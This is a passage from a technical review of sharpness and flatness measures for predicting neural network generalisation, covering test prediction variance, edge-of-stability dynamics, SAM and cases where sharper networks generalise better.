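Judging a measure by its worst case is strict, since one bad pair of set-ups counts as much as a hundred. That is appropriate for explaining generalisation, but a measure that is right in nine comparisons out of ten is still useful for choosing a good network. Dziugaite and colleagues don't require a measure to hold up under every possible intervention. They give the example of a linear classifier, whose answers stay the same when its weights are multiplied by any positive number. Changing the length of the weight vector after training therefore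 doesn't affect the classifier's error, but the length can still predict that error as long as the usual training method chose it.

In a more recent critique, *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined changes that barely affect test error. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on small pictures of clothing and switched only the optimiser. With few training images, the path norm, which sums up the strength of all paths from input to output, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1, while test error hardly changed. A PAC-Bayes measure that combines the size of the weights with the random noise they tolerate changed much less. But its values were nearly the same for networks trained on MNIST digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the datasets' difficulty, and with it the networks' test error, differed greatly.

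Zhang and Louis also report that such measures typically don't change when some of the correct labels are replaced with wrong ones. Normalised sharpness is an exception, since it strongly distinguished networks trained on different shares of random labels. Their finding still shows that a measure can be useful for comparing networks on one dataset without reflecting how hard the dataset is. They propose that anyone who introduces a new measure should report how it behaves under different optimisers and learning rates, on datasets of different difficulty, and during further training after the training error has reached zero.

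### Choosing networks for corrupted images

The studies above use test images from the same source as the training images. Nakai and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using three convolutional network designs. Many sharpness measures that correlated positively with the generalisation gap on clean images also did so on corrupted images, while some other kinds of measure became informative only on corrupted images.

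In addition to the correlations, each measure was used to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. A score of 0 means the measure always chose the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, and 1 means it always chose the one with the largest.

| How the network was chosen | Average score | Choices among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.132 | 58% |
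| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 65% |
| Worst-case sharpness, unscaled | 0.144 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |

Sharpness thus predicted the gap at least as well as the ordinary method of setting some images aside, and it didn't need those images. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that sharpness was better. The experiment also tested predictions of the gap rather than of accuracy, and a poor network can have a small gap. This risk was limited because the comparison included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so such a network can misclassify no more than about 1.4% of its training images. But Nakai and colleagues did not set the loss limit in advance, and they call the ranking exploratory.

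They also applied the pairwise test of Dziugaite and colleagues. For one of the designs, many measures were wrong about half the time or more when the two networks differed in learning rate, which can affect sharpness and test error in separate ways. Several sharpness measures were much more reliable when the networks differed in weight decay. A measure's average score is therefore of little use for tuning the learning rate.

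### Test prediction variance

Most of these measures track the loss or the accuracy. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, instead measures how far a network's outputs move. If δ is a small random change to the weights w, with an average of zero, test prediction variance is

TPV = E[‖f(x; w + δ) − f(x; w)‖²]

where the average is over test inputs x and weight changes δ. For a network with a single output, it reduces to a simple formula in three steps:

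1. For a small change, f(x; w + δ) ≈ f(x; w) + J(x)δ, where J(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight.
2. The squared change in the output is therefore (J(x)δ)², which is the same as Tr(J(x)ᵀJ(x)·δδᵀ).
3. The input and the weight change are independent, so the two factors can be averaged separately. This gives TPV ≈ Tr(H·C), with H = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] and C = E[δδᵀ].

H measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space, and C measures how far the weights tend to move in each direction. H is roughly proportional to the Hessian of the loss when a network trained on squared error fits its data closely, but the two generally differ.

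Plain Gaussian noise perturbs each weight independently with the same variance σ², so C is σ² times the identity matrix and TPV is σ²·Tr(H). Noise proportional to each weight's size has a different C. Rounding weights to multiples of a step s acts roughly like independent noise with variance s²/12, so rounding with a step of 0.25 resembles Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.07.

To connect TPV with test error, Arpit considers the squared error of the perturbed network when the correct outputs contain no noise. Since the weight changes average to zero, this error is approximately

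expected test error = TPV + test error of the original network

A network with a squared error of 0.04 and a TPV of 0.01 will therefore have an average squared error of 0.05 under noise. But the equation gives only the error added by the noise, so it doesn't imply that a network with a low TPV has a low error without noise. Arpit describes the relation between the two as empirical.

### Why training and test inputs give the same answer

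To be widely useful, TPV must be measurable without test inputs. Arpit proves that, for Gaussian-like noise of equal size in all weights, its values on training and test inputs converge as the network gets wider and the number of examples grows. Before training, the slopes J(x) can't depend on whether x belongs to the training set, because the weights are random. Training hardly changes these slopes in a very wide network, so their averages over large training and test samples from the same source are nearly equal.

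The training and test values of TPV agreed even far outside the conditions of the proof. Across 324 configurations of synthetic data and small networks, each with 1,000 training examples, TPV varied by more than five orders of magnitude, but the training and test values stayed close. This held even for networks one neuron wide, and for both large and small generalisation gaps. The two values differed widely with ten training examples, and they also diverged when the weight changes were large.

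This makes TPV convenient to estimate, but comparing a network's training and test TPV does not show how well it generalises. A network that has memorised its training images can be just as sensitive to weight changes on new images as on those it memorised. Finding any link with test error requires comparing the TPV of different networks.

### Weight changes from refitting noisy labels

In most of the experiments linking TPV to test loss, Arpit takes a trained network, slightly alters the labels or the network's own outputs at random, and continues training to fit these altered targets. The perturbation δ is the resulting change in the weights, rather than Gaussian noise added to them.

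This tests something quite different from the basic experiment. Suppose one direction in weight space changes the training outputs by 10 per unit and another by 0.1. To correct an error of 1, the weights must move by 0.1 in the first direction or by 10 in the second. Refitting therefore moves the weights furthest in directions to which the training outputs are least sensitive, whereas random noise does most of its damage in the most sensitive ones. For a complete refit by the shortest route, Arpit derives

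TPV ≈ σ² · Σ Bᵢ/sᵢ²

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, sᵢ is the sensitivity of the training outputs to direction i, and Bᵢ is the average squared sensitivity of the test outputs to the same direction. The sum is large if some direction strongly affects the test outputs but hardly affects the training outputs.

A network that fits every altered target has moved each training output by exactly the added noise, so its training-set TPV is σ² however flat or sharp it is. The measure can therefore only distinguish networks that don't fully fit the altered targets. For those networks, it seems to reflect how readily they follow random changes in their targets, which may well be related to overfitting but isn't the same as tolerating weight noise.

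Arpit trained the same network with seven strengths of weight decay and estimated Tr(H), which determines the response to plain Gaussian noise. Networks with a lower Tr(H) were no less sensitive to refitting on noisy labels. The TPV from refitting on the training set did predict this sensitivity on the test set, as expected from the agreement between the two. Arpit relies on earlier work, such as that of Keskar and colleagues, for the link between plain noise and test error, and reports no new experiments on it.

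### The U-shaped relation with test loss

With these weight changes, networks with lower TPV often had lower test loss. Among image classifiers of one design trained on CIFAR-100, the wider networks had lower TPV and lower test loss. Among several pretrained ImageNet classifiers, those with lower TPV typically had higher accuracy. Arpit also trained networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 with five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident answers. Within each design, ranking the combinations by TPV on the training set gave nearly the same order as ranking them by test loss, provided that the networks fitted their training data well.

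Lower TPV goes with lower test loss only among networks that fit their training data well. Arpit kept the network design fixed and gradually strengthened one of these three techniques. At first, TPV and test loss fell together, because the technique reduced overfitting. Beyond a certain strength, the network could no longer fit its training data, and test loss rose while TPV continued to fall. Plotting test loss against TPV therefore gives a U shape.

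Like the network with near-zero weights described at the start, an underfitted network can tolerate noise simply because its outputs vary little between images. A low TPV is therefore a good sign only if the training loss is also low.

The same two phases can occur within a single training run. Arpit trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 30% wrong labels and tracked its TPV on the training set. While the network was learning to fit the labels, TPV rose along with training accuracy. Validation accuracy also rose, then dipped as the network began to fit the wrong labels. After TPV peaked, it fell while validation accuracy recovered. Comparing two checkpoints from the early phase by TPV could therefore easily favour the worse one.

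When Arpit adapted four ImageNet networks to pet photographs with 10% of the labels wrong, lower TPV consistently went with higher validation accuracy within each architecture, but less clearly across architectures.

### A flatness measure for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, return to curvature but avoid estimating it with random draws. They adapt relative flatness to the last layer of a convolutional network, which averages the features over the image and turns the averages into class scores. For this layer the curvature has an exact formula. Leaving out the details of how they divide the features into channels, their measure is the average over images of

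‖φ‖² · Σ ‖k_t‖² · p_t(1 − p_t), summed over classes t

where φ is the averaged feature vector, k_t is the list of weights for class t, and p_t is the probability the network gives to that class. As with relative flatness in general, a low value means a flat minimum, and rescaling the whole layer doesn't change it.

They tested the measure on 84 ResNet-18 classifiers they had adapted from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. Its rank correlation with the gap between validation and training loss was 0.76, and a straight-line fit explained about a third of the variation in the gap. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, who used a different rank correlation and controlled for each setting. Part of the relation comes from the optimiser, since stochastic gradient descent with momentum gave both flatter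 minima and smaller gaps than AdamW at every learning rate.

The rank correlation depended heavily on the architecture. It was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.12 for VGG-16. A correlation of 0.12 is almost no help in choosing between two networks, although Taleghani and colleagues interpret the results as consistent support across architectures. They also tried stopping training once the measure had settled. Networks trained this way reached an average accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 79.7% for the usual rule based on validation loss. However, the measure never settled within the limit of 100 passes through the data, while the usual rule stopped training after 40 on average, so the improvement may simply be due to longer training.

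The factor p_t(1 − p_t) shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so confident classifiers also look flat by this measure. This may explain the results Taleghani and colleagues got when they trained on altered copies of the images, with 20 runs per method.

| Data augmentation | Test accuracy | Measured value (low = flat) | Rank correlation with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 2.51 | 0.58 |
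| Random crops and mirror images | 82.1% | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Among networks trained with the same augmentation, the flatter ones tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. However, the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest overall and had the lowest test accuracy, so using flatness to decide whether to augment the data would lead to the wrong choice. Augmentation makes the training task harder, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, so the augmented networks probably look sharper because they are less confident.

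## Cases where better models tolerate less noise

Most studies supporting the link used convolutional networks on small images, and even there the flattest networks were not always the best. With transformers and larger datasets, the correlation between sharpness and test error often disappears or turns negative, meaning that sharper networks make fewer errors.

### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

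Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two versions of the flat-minimum idea. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which might point to a causal link. The weak hypothesis is only that the flattest networks generalise well. Sharp networks that generalise, such as a rescaled copy of a good network, are consistent with the weak hypothesis, but a flat network with high test error is evidence against it.

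They measured adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbations to each weight's size, on three collections of trained networks:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout
- CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and 71 copies of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings
- 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in their random seed

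They also used test data that differ from the training data, since people often expect flat networks to perform better under such shifts. ImageNet-A contains photographs that many classifiers mislabel, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. HANS contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail.

The table shows rank correlations between test error and worst-case sharpness. The search for the worst case could change each weight by up to 0.2% of its size, or 0.05% for BERT.

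| Networks | Test data | Outputs normalised | Not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | ImageNet-A | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| BERT | HANS, shared words | −0.09 | −0.24 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis has support in any of these settings. The weak hypothesis fails because, without normalisation, the flattest vision transformers tended to have the highest test errors. Transformers first trained on a larger image collection also generalised much better than the 56 in the table, despite higher worst-case sharpness.

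Average-case sharpness with normalised outputs did better for the 56 vision transformers. Its positive correlation with test error on ImageNet also held on the shifted datasets, at 0.29 to 0.44. But for the transformers first trained on the larger collection, the measure's correlation on ImageNet was between −0.11 and −0.25, and there was no way to know beforehand which group it would work for.

The BERT copies made nearly the same number of errors on MNLI, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. That explanation doesn't apply to HANS, where accuracy on one part ranged from 5% to 55%.

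Incomplete training, which can make worst-case sharpness reflect the slope of the loss, is another possible explanation, but it can't fully explain these cases. The CIFAR-10 experiment mentioned earlier started with 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers, and left out any with more than 1% training error. For the transformers, all 48 versions of sharpness tested had a negative correlation with test error, from −0.04 to −0.68. For the ResNets, raw sharpness had a positive correlation in all 16 versions, though never above 0.30. Adaptive sharpness without normalised outputs, which is supposed to be the better measure, had a negative correlation in 14 of 16.

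### Sharpness by layer in interpolated CLIP models

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet often makes it less accurate on images from a different distribution. One remedy is to mix the original weights w₀ with the fine-tuned weights w₁, using αw₀ + (1 − α)w₁ for some α between 0 and 1. For some fine-tuned copies, an intermediate mixture is more accurate on these images than the original CLIP, but for others every mixture is less accurate than the original.

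*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) examined nine fine-tuned copies and tested the mixtures on ImageNet-A. The average-case adaptive sharpness of the whole network did not predict a mixture's accuracy, but sharpness measured by perturbing one layer at a time was more informative. In the copies that failed, at least one layer had a sharpness close to zero. In the successful copies, such a layer appeared at the mixture with the highest accuracy, after which accuracy began to fall. Setting a random half of the weights in these layers to zero before mixing prevented the collapse in two of the failing copies.

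This is some evidence that a single figure for the whole network can hide useful information. It doesn't support the flat-minimum hypothesis, because an extremely flat layer was a bad sign here. The layer-by-layer results also cover only four copies. Abdollahpoorrostam measured sharpness on the shifted images, so the method needs labelled examples of the data the network will be used on.

### How the learning rate limits sharpness

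Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that sharpness mostly reflects training settings, above all the learning rate η, which determines how far the weights move at each step. The stability limit mentioned earlier connects the two. With a single weight w and a loss of ½aw², where a is the curvature, it follows in a few lines:

1. The slope of the loss at w is aw.
2. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so w becomes w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w.
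3. After t steps from a starting value w₀, the weight is (1 − ηa)ᵗw₀.
4. This shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η.

With a = 20 and η = 0.09, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8. The weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom, and after ten steps it is at 11% of its starting value. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is six times as far from the minimum as at the start. In a quadratic loss with many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each direction of curvature, so the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian has to stay below 2/η.

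A neural network's loss is not quadratic, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the limit still governs training when every step uses all the training data (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, 2021). The largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss jumps. Training continues without diverging, and the eigenvalue stays at or just above 2/η while the loss fluctuates but falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

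In one experiment, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of η = 0.01, which puts the limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, 2/η, at 200. Cutting the learning rate to 0.0067 raised the limit to 300, and the eigenvalue immediately began to climb again. In a VGG network trained with extremely small steps, the largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The learning rate therefore often determines how sharp the final network is. With small batches, the eigenvalue doesn't settle at a fixed level, but higher learning rates still lower it.

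### A common cause

When ResNets train from random weights, a high learning rate often lowers both sharpness and test error. This produces a positive correlation between the two even if neither affects the other.

Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate has the opposite effect on shifted data. The original model learned features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and large steps overwrite more of them. The resulting networks are flatter but make more errors on unusual images, consistent with the negative correlations in the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises, both in these CLIP networks and in their CIFAR-10 networks, so correcting for rescaling does not remove the problem.

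This account also weakens some of the favourable evidence. Like the learning rate, batch size and momentum affect how noisy the training steps are, and so does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. If a study varies all of these, the results may therefore largely be one effect measured several times. Jiang and colleagues' results for depth are harder to explain this way, because depth isn't one of these settings.

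### Changing the largest eigenvalue without improving generalisation

If a small maximum Hessian eigenvalue caused good generalisation, lowering it by any method should reduce test error. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested several methods in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, mostly with a VGG-11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to 99% training accuracy so that differences in fit could not explain the results.

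| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Very high dropout, on pictures of clothing | Falls | Falls |
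| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | About the same | Rises |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights. With batches of 100, the results for both SAM and the learning rate matched the flat-minimum hypothesis. With batches of 5,000, the eigenvalue still fell, but test accuracy no longer improved. Networks trained with small and large batches could also have about the same eigenvalue but very different test accuracy.

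These experiments are closer to a causal test than a ranking of finished networks is, but each change to training affects more than sharpness. A fall in the largest eigenvalue might have helped the large-batch networks while something else about the higher learning rate harmed them by the same amount. It would be odd for the effects to cancel out like this with the learning rate, SAM and dropout alike, so the largest eigenvalue is probably not what makes these methods work.

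Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one measure and say that the trace of the Hessian might behave differently. Their conclusion may therefore not apply to random noise, because the damage from random noise depends on the trace, which can rank networks differently, as in the 50-dimensional example.

### Muon and other optimisers

Muon is a recent optimiser that adjusts each layer's weight matrix as a whole, making its steps about equally large in all the main directions of the matrix. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 64 times with each of the three.

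With a fixed learning rate, the sharper runs of each optimiser tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The linear correlation between adaptive sharpness and the gap was 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the optimiser. This relationship did not hold across optimisers. Muon's runs had less than half the adaptive sharpness of Adam's on average, but their gap was larger, at 7 percentage points compared with 4. SGD was about two and a half times as sharp as Muon and also had a gap of 7 points. Its validation accuracy was only 80%, compared with 90% for Muon, a difference that can't be inferred from the gap or the sharpness alone.

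The correlation within each optimiser disappeared when the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in most practical work. Muon now reached the sharpest solutions of the three and the highest accuracy on validation images, 94% against 92% for the others. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the generalisation gaps of runs with the same optimiser had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which leaves very little variation for any measure to predict.

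Muon also complicates the explanation based on the learning rate. For optimisers such as Adam, the curvature, once corrected for how the optimiser scales its steps, stays near a limit similar to 2/η. In separate full-batch experiments, Čović and colleagues found that Muon's corrected curvature rose well above the corresponding limit without training becoming unstable. They don't know what limit, if any, applies to Muon. The same learning rate can therefore lead to quite different sharpness with different optimisers.

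### Better training methods that give sharper networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared ordinary training with three common methods for improving generalisation: weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They trained 240 networks each of ResNet-18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10, using six combinations of these methods, two batch sizes, two learning rates and ten random seeds. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so chance differences at the start could not favour one method.

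The table gives the averages for ResNet-18 at one batch size and learning rate. High values of both measures mean a sharp network.

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
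| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Networks from ordinary training were the flattest and the least accurate. The most accurate networks were over a hundred times as sharp by both measures. They also did better on corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A third measure, the average change in loss under small random perturbations of the weights, showed a similar pattern, except that adding SAM to augmentation lowered it.

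Sharper networks were not always more accurate, though. Weight decay roughly doubled sharpness but left accuracy almost unimproved. The strongest version of SAM tested produced sharp networks with only 62.9% accuracy, while the weakest produced networks that were slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. On TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, SAM at its standard strength also improved accuracy and made the networks a little flatter.

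Much of the difference between augmented and other networks may come from confidence, which makes a classifier look flat. The ordinary networks had a training loss of about 0.0001. The augmented ones got about 1% of their training images wrong, and since each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, those errors alone give an average loss of about 0.007, 70 times that of the ordinary networks. The measures used here do not normalise the outputs, so they can't separate the effect of confidence from a real difference in noise tolerance. The networks trained with SAM alone are a better test, because they fitted the training images as well as the ordinary ones did. They were still two to three times as sharp by the measures in the table.

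### Sharpness and intricate decision boundaries

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned. A classifier's decision boundary is the border between inputs it assigns to different classes. If the boundary has to run through a narrow space, the weights must be precise, whether or not the boundary is in the right place.

They tested this by training small networks to tell apart two concentric circles, one for each class, using 100 points. They enlarged the inner circle step by step until it almost touched the outer one, and trained 100 networks at each size. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but networks trained on closer circles were sharper by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness.

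A one-dimensional example shows why. If two classes are 1 apart and the boundary lies halfway between them, the boundary can move by nearly 0.5 in either direction without causing an error. If the classes are 0.1 apart, it can move by only nearly 0.05, so much smaller changes to the weights cause errors.

When Mason-Williams and colleagues instead gave some of the points random labels, the networks also became sharper but generalised poorly. Their boundaries had to wind around individual points. High sharpness can therefore come from memorising noise or from solving a problem that needs a precise boundary. The increase in sharpness was much larger with random labels, especially as measured by relative flatness, so the amount of sharpness may still help distinguish the two cases.

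The circle experiment changes the problem as well as the network, whereas the flat-minimum hypothesis is usually about different solutions to the same problem. The experiment shows that one can't compare sharpness between datasets, but a flatter network could still be the better choice on any one of them. Applying the idea to augmentation requires assuming that the altered images force the network to learn a more intricate function. This is plausible, but Mason-Williams and colleagues have no formal definition of intricacy, and they say the causal relations between training method, function and sharpness remain unresolved.

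### Simpson's paradox

A correlation can hold within every group and reverse when one combines the groups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose someone trains six networks, three of them with data augmentation (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | No | 2 | 11% |
| 3 | No | 3 | 12% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 5% |
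| 5 | Yes | 5 | 6% |
| 6 | Yes | 6 | 7% |

Within each group, the sharper network always has the higher error, so the rank correlation is 1. But every network trained with augmentation is sharper and has lower error than every network trained without it. Of the 15 pairs, 6 have the expected order and 9 have the opposite order, so the overall correlation is −0.2.

Among the ResNets that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness correlated strongly with test error when the networks shared the same augmentation, but the overall correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise found that flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without any of the three aids, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM.

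Which correlation matters depends on the decision. Among networks 4, 5 and 6, the flattest is the best choice. But sharpness would give the wrong answer about whether to use augmentation at all, as it did in the experiments of Taleghani and colleagues. Simpson's paradox doesn't explain all the failures, since the vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed no strong positive correlation even within groups.

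### Whether the measure is at fault

Each of these failures could mean that noise tolerance has little to do with generalisation in that setting, or that the researchers measured it badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that no single measure could work for all data. They use the simple networks mentioned earlier, which multiply each input i by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and add up the results, so input i has the coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. They consider networks that fit the data perfectly, with uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs and noise scaled to cancel the effect of rescaling. In this case, average-case sharpness depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness depends on the largest absolute value.

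Of two solutions with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the first is flatter on average because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2, but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is 0.5 rather than 1. A small sum better predicts good generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum does if all of them matter about equally. The right measure can't be chosen from the training loss alone. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such models on data where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the appropriate measure reached a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Nobody knows what the appropriate measure would be for images or text.

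For transformers, da Silva and colleagues attribute these cases to the way flatness is measured, but their correction for the symmetries of attention layers strengthened the expected positive correlation for BERT and a negative one for vision transformers. If faults in the old measure had merely obscured a benefit of flatness in vision transformers, correcting them should have moved the correlation towards positive values.

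## Whether training for noise tolerance improves generalisation

Correlations can't show whether noise tolerance affects generalisation, so some researchers train networks to be more or less tolerant of changes in their weights and compare their test errors with those of ordinary networks.

### Random noise and SAM

The simplest method is random weight perturbation, which repeats three steps for each batch of training examples:

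1. Draw Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ and add it to the weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss at the noisy weights w + ε.
3. Go back to the original weights and use that gradient to update them, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate.

Over many steps, this lowers the average loss under noise, which is roughly L(w) + (σ²/2)·tr(H). The method therefore trains directly for low average-case sharpness and needs little more compute than ordinary training.

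SAM uses a harmful change instead of a random one. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted to minimise the largest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. A full search for that maximum at every step would take too long, so they approximate it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights w.
2. Take an ascent step of length ρ in the direction of g, to w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss were a straight slope, this would be the worst point within reach.
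3. Compute the gradient g′ at that point.
4. Go back to w and update it to w − ηg′.

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes about twice as long. The approximation also ignores how the ascent step changes with w. When Foret and colleagues included this effect in a first experiment, the results got worse, an early sign that SAM's success may not come from minimising its stated objective.

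A single weight w with loss ½aw², where a is the curvature, shows how SAM avoids narrow valleys. The ascent step always moves the weight ρ further from the minimum, so for positive w the update is w − ηa(w + ρ). Near the minimum this update overshoots, and the weight ends up jumping between two points, each ηaρ/(2 − ηa) from the minimum. With η = 0.1, that distance is about 0.05ρ for a = 1 and ρ for a = 10. SAM can therefore settle near the bottom of a wide valley, but in a narrow one it keeps making large jumps and may leave for a flatter region.

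Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a limit for networks with many weights. Under several simplifying assumptions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any perfect fit where SAM is stable satisfies

λ_max ≤ ∛(bΓ / (2ρη²))

where b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. Doubling the radius ρ lowers this limit by 21%. They also trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with different radii, batch sizes and learning rates. Larger radii consistently went with smaller eigenvalues, but test accuracy could fall once the radius became too large. A large radius may also simply make training harder, so these networks don't show that the additional flatness did the damage.

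### The original gains and what might explain them

Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the test error of a WideResNet from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with SAM for 200 passes through the data had an error of 18.5%, compared with 20.3% for the best result from ordinary training with up to 400 passes. The improvement was largest when training labels were wrong. When they randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, test accuracy was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM. In a separate WideResNet, SAM also reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from about 24 to 1.

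One would expect this if flatness caused generalisation, but that explanation doesn't fit the later cases in which SAM improved only flatness or only accuracy.

The theorem that motivated SAM doesn't explain the gains either. It bounds the test loss by the worst training loss within radius ρ, plus a term that depends on ‖w‖²/ρ². But the underlying PAC-Bayes bound uses the average loss under random noise, which is lower than the worst-case loss. If that bound explained SAM's success, training with random noise of a similar length should work at least as well.

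Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tested whether training for noise tolerance improves generalisation, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. In one version of SAM, they replaced the ascent direction with a random direction of the same length. They also tried ordinary random weight perturbation with much larger noise. They averaged the results over the last 50 of 250 epochs and over three random seeds.

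| Training method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Yes | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| SAM with random directions | Yes | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary | No | 100.0% | 78.1% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.075 | No | 95.7% | 80.1% |

Random steps as long as SAM's made no difference. This isn't surprising, because a random step of length 0.1, for example, changes each of the 11 million or so weights by only about 0.00003 and mostly misses the steep directions. Noise with σ = 0.075, which has a length of about 250, brought validation accuracy close to SAM's, but the network no longer fitted all its training images. The noise may therefore have helped by making it harder to memorise the training set, as other forms of regularisation do. SAM improved validation accuracy while the network still fitted every training image, so it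 probably works differently.

The same team also penalised the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the last layer. Both penalties helped somewhat, but the networks still performed well below those trained with SAM. The team then recorded the perturbations from a SAM run, summarised them by their average and spread over every ten batches, and drew new perturbations from these summaries in an independent run. Without additional noise, validation accuracy reached at most 78.6%, barely above ordinary training. SAM may help because each perturbation exactly matches the current batch, and the summaries lose this match, but the team did not establish the mechanism. They tested only one design and one dataset.

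### When the flattest networks fail

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) test whether flatness is enough for generalisation, using a task simple enough for proofs. In their experiments, each input is a list of 30 numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers and train on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and train using SAM with one example per batch, because earlier theory had shown that this version favours perfect fits with a small trace.

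| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Does SAM find a network that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases in the first layer | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, given suitable training data | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A network with biases can memorise the training set by using a separate neuron for each example. Each input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, so it lies further out in some direction than all the other corners. A neuron can respond to that direction, with a bias that keeps it off for every other input. With 100 such neurons, the network gets every training example right and outputs zero for all other inputs.

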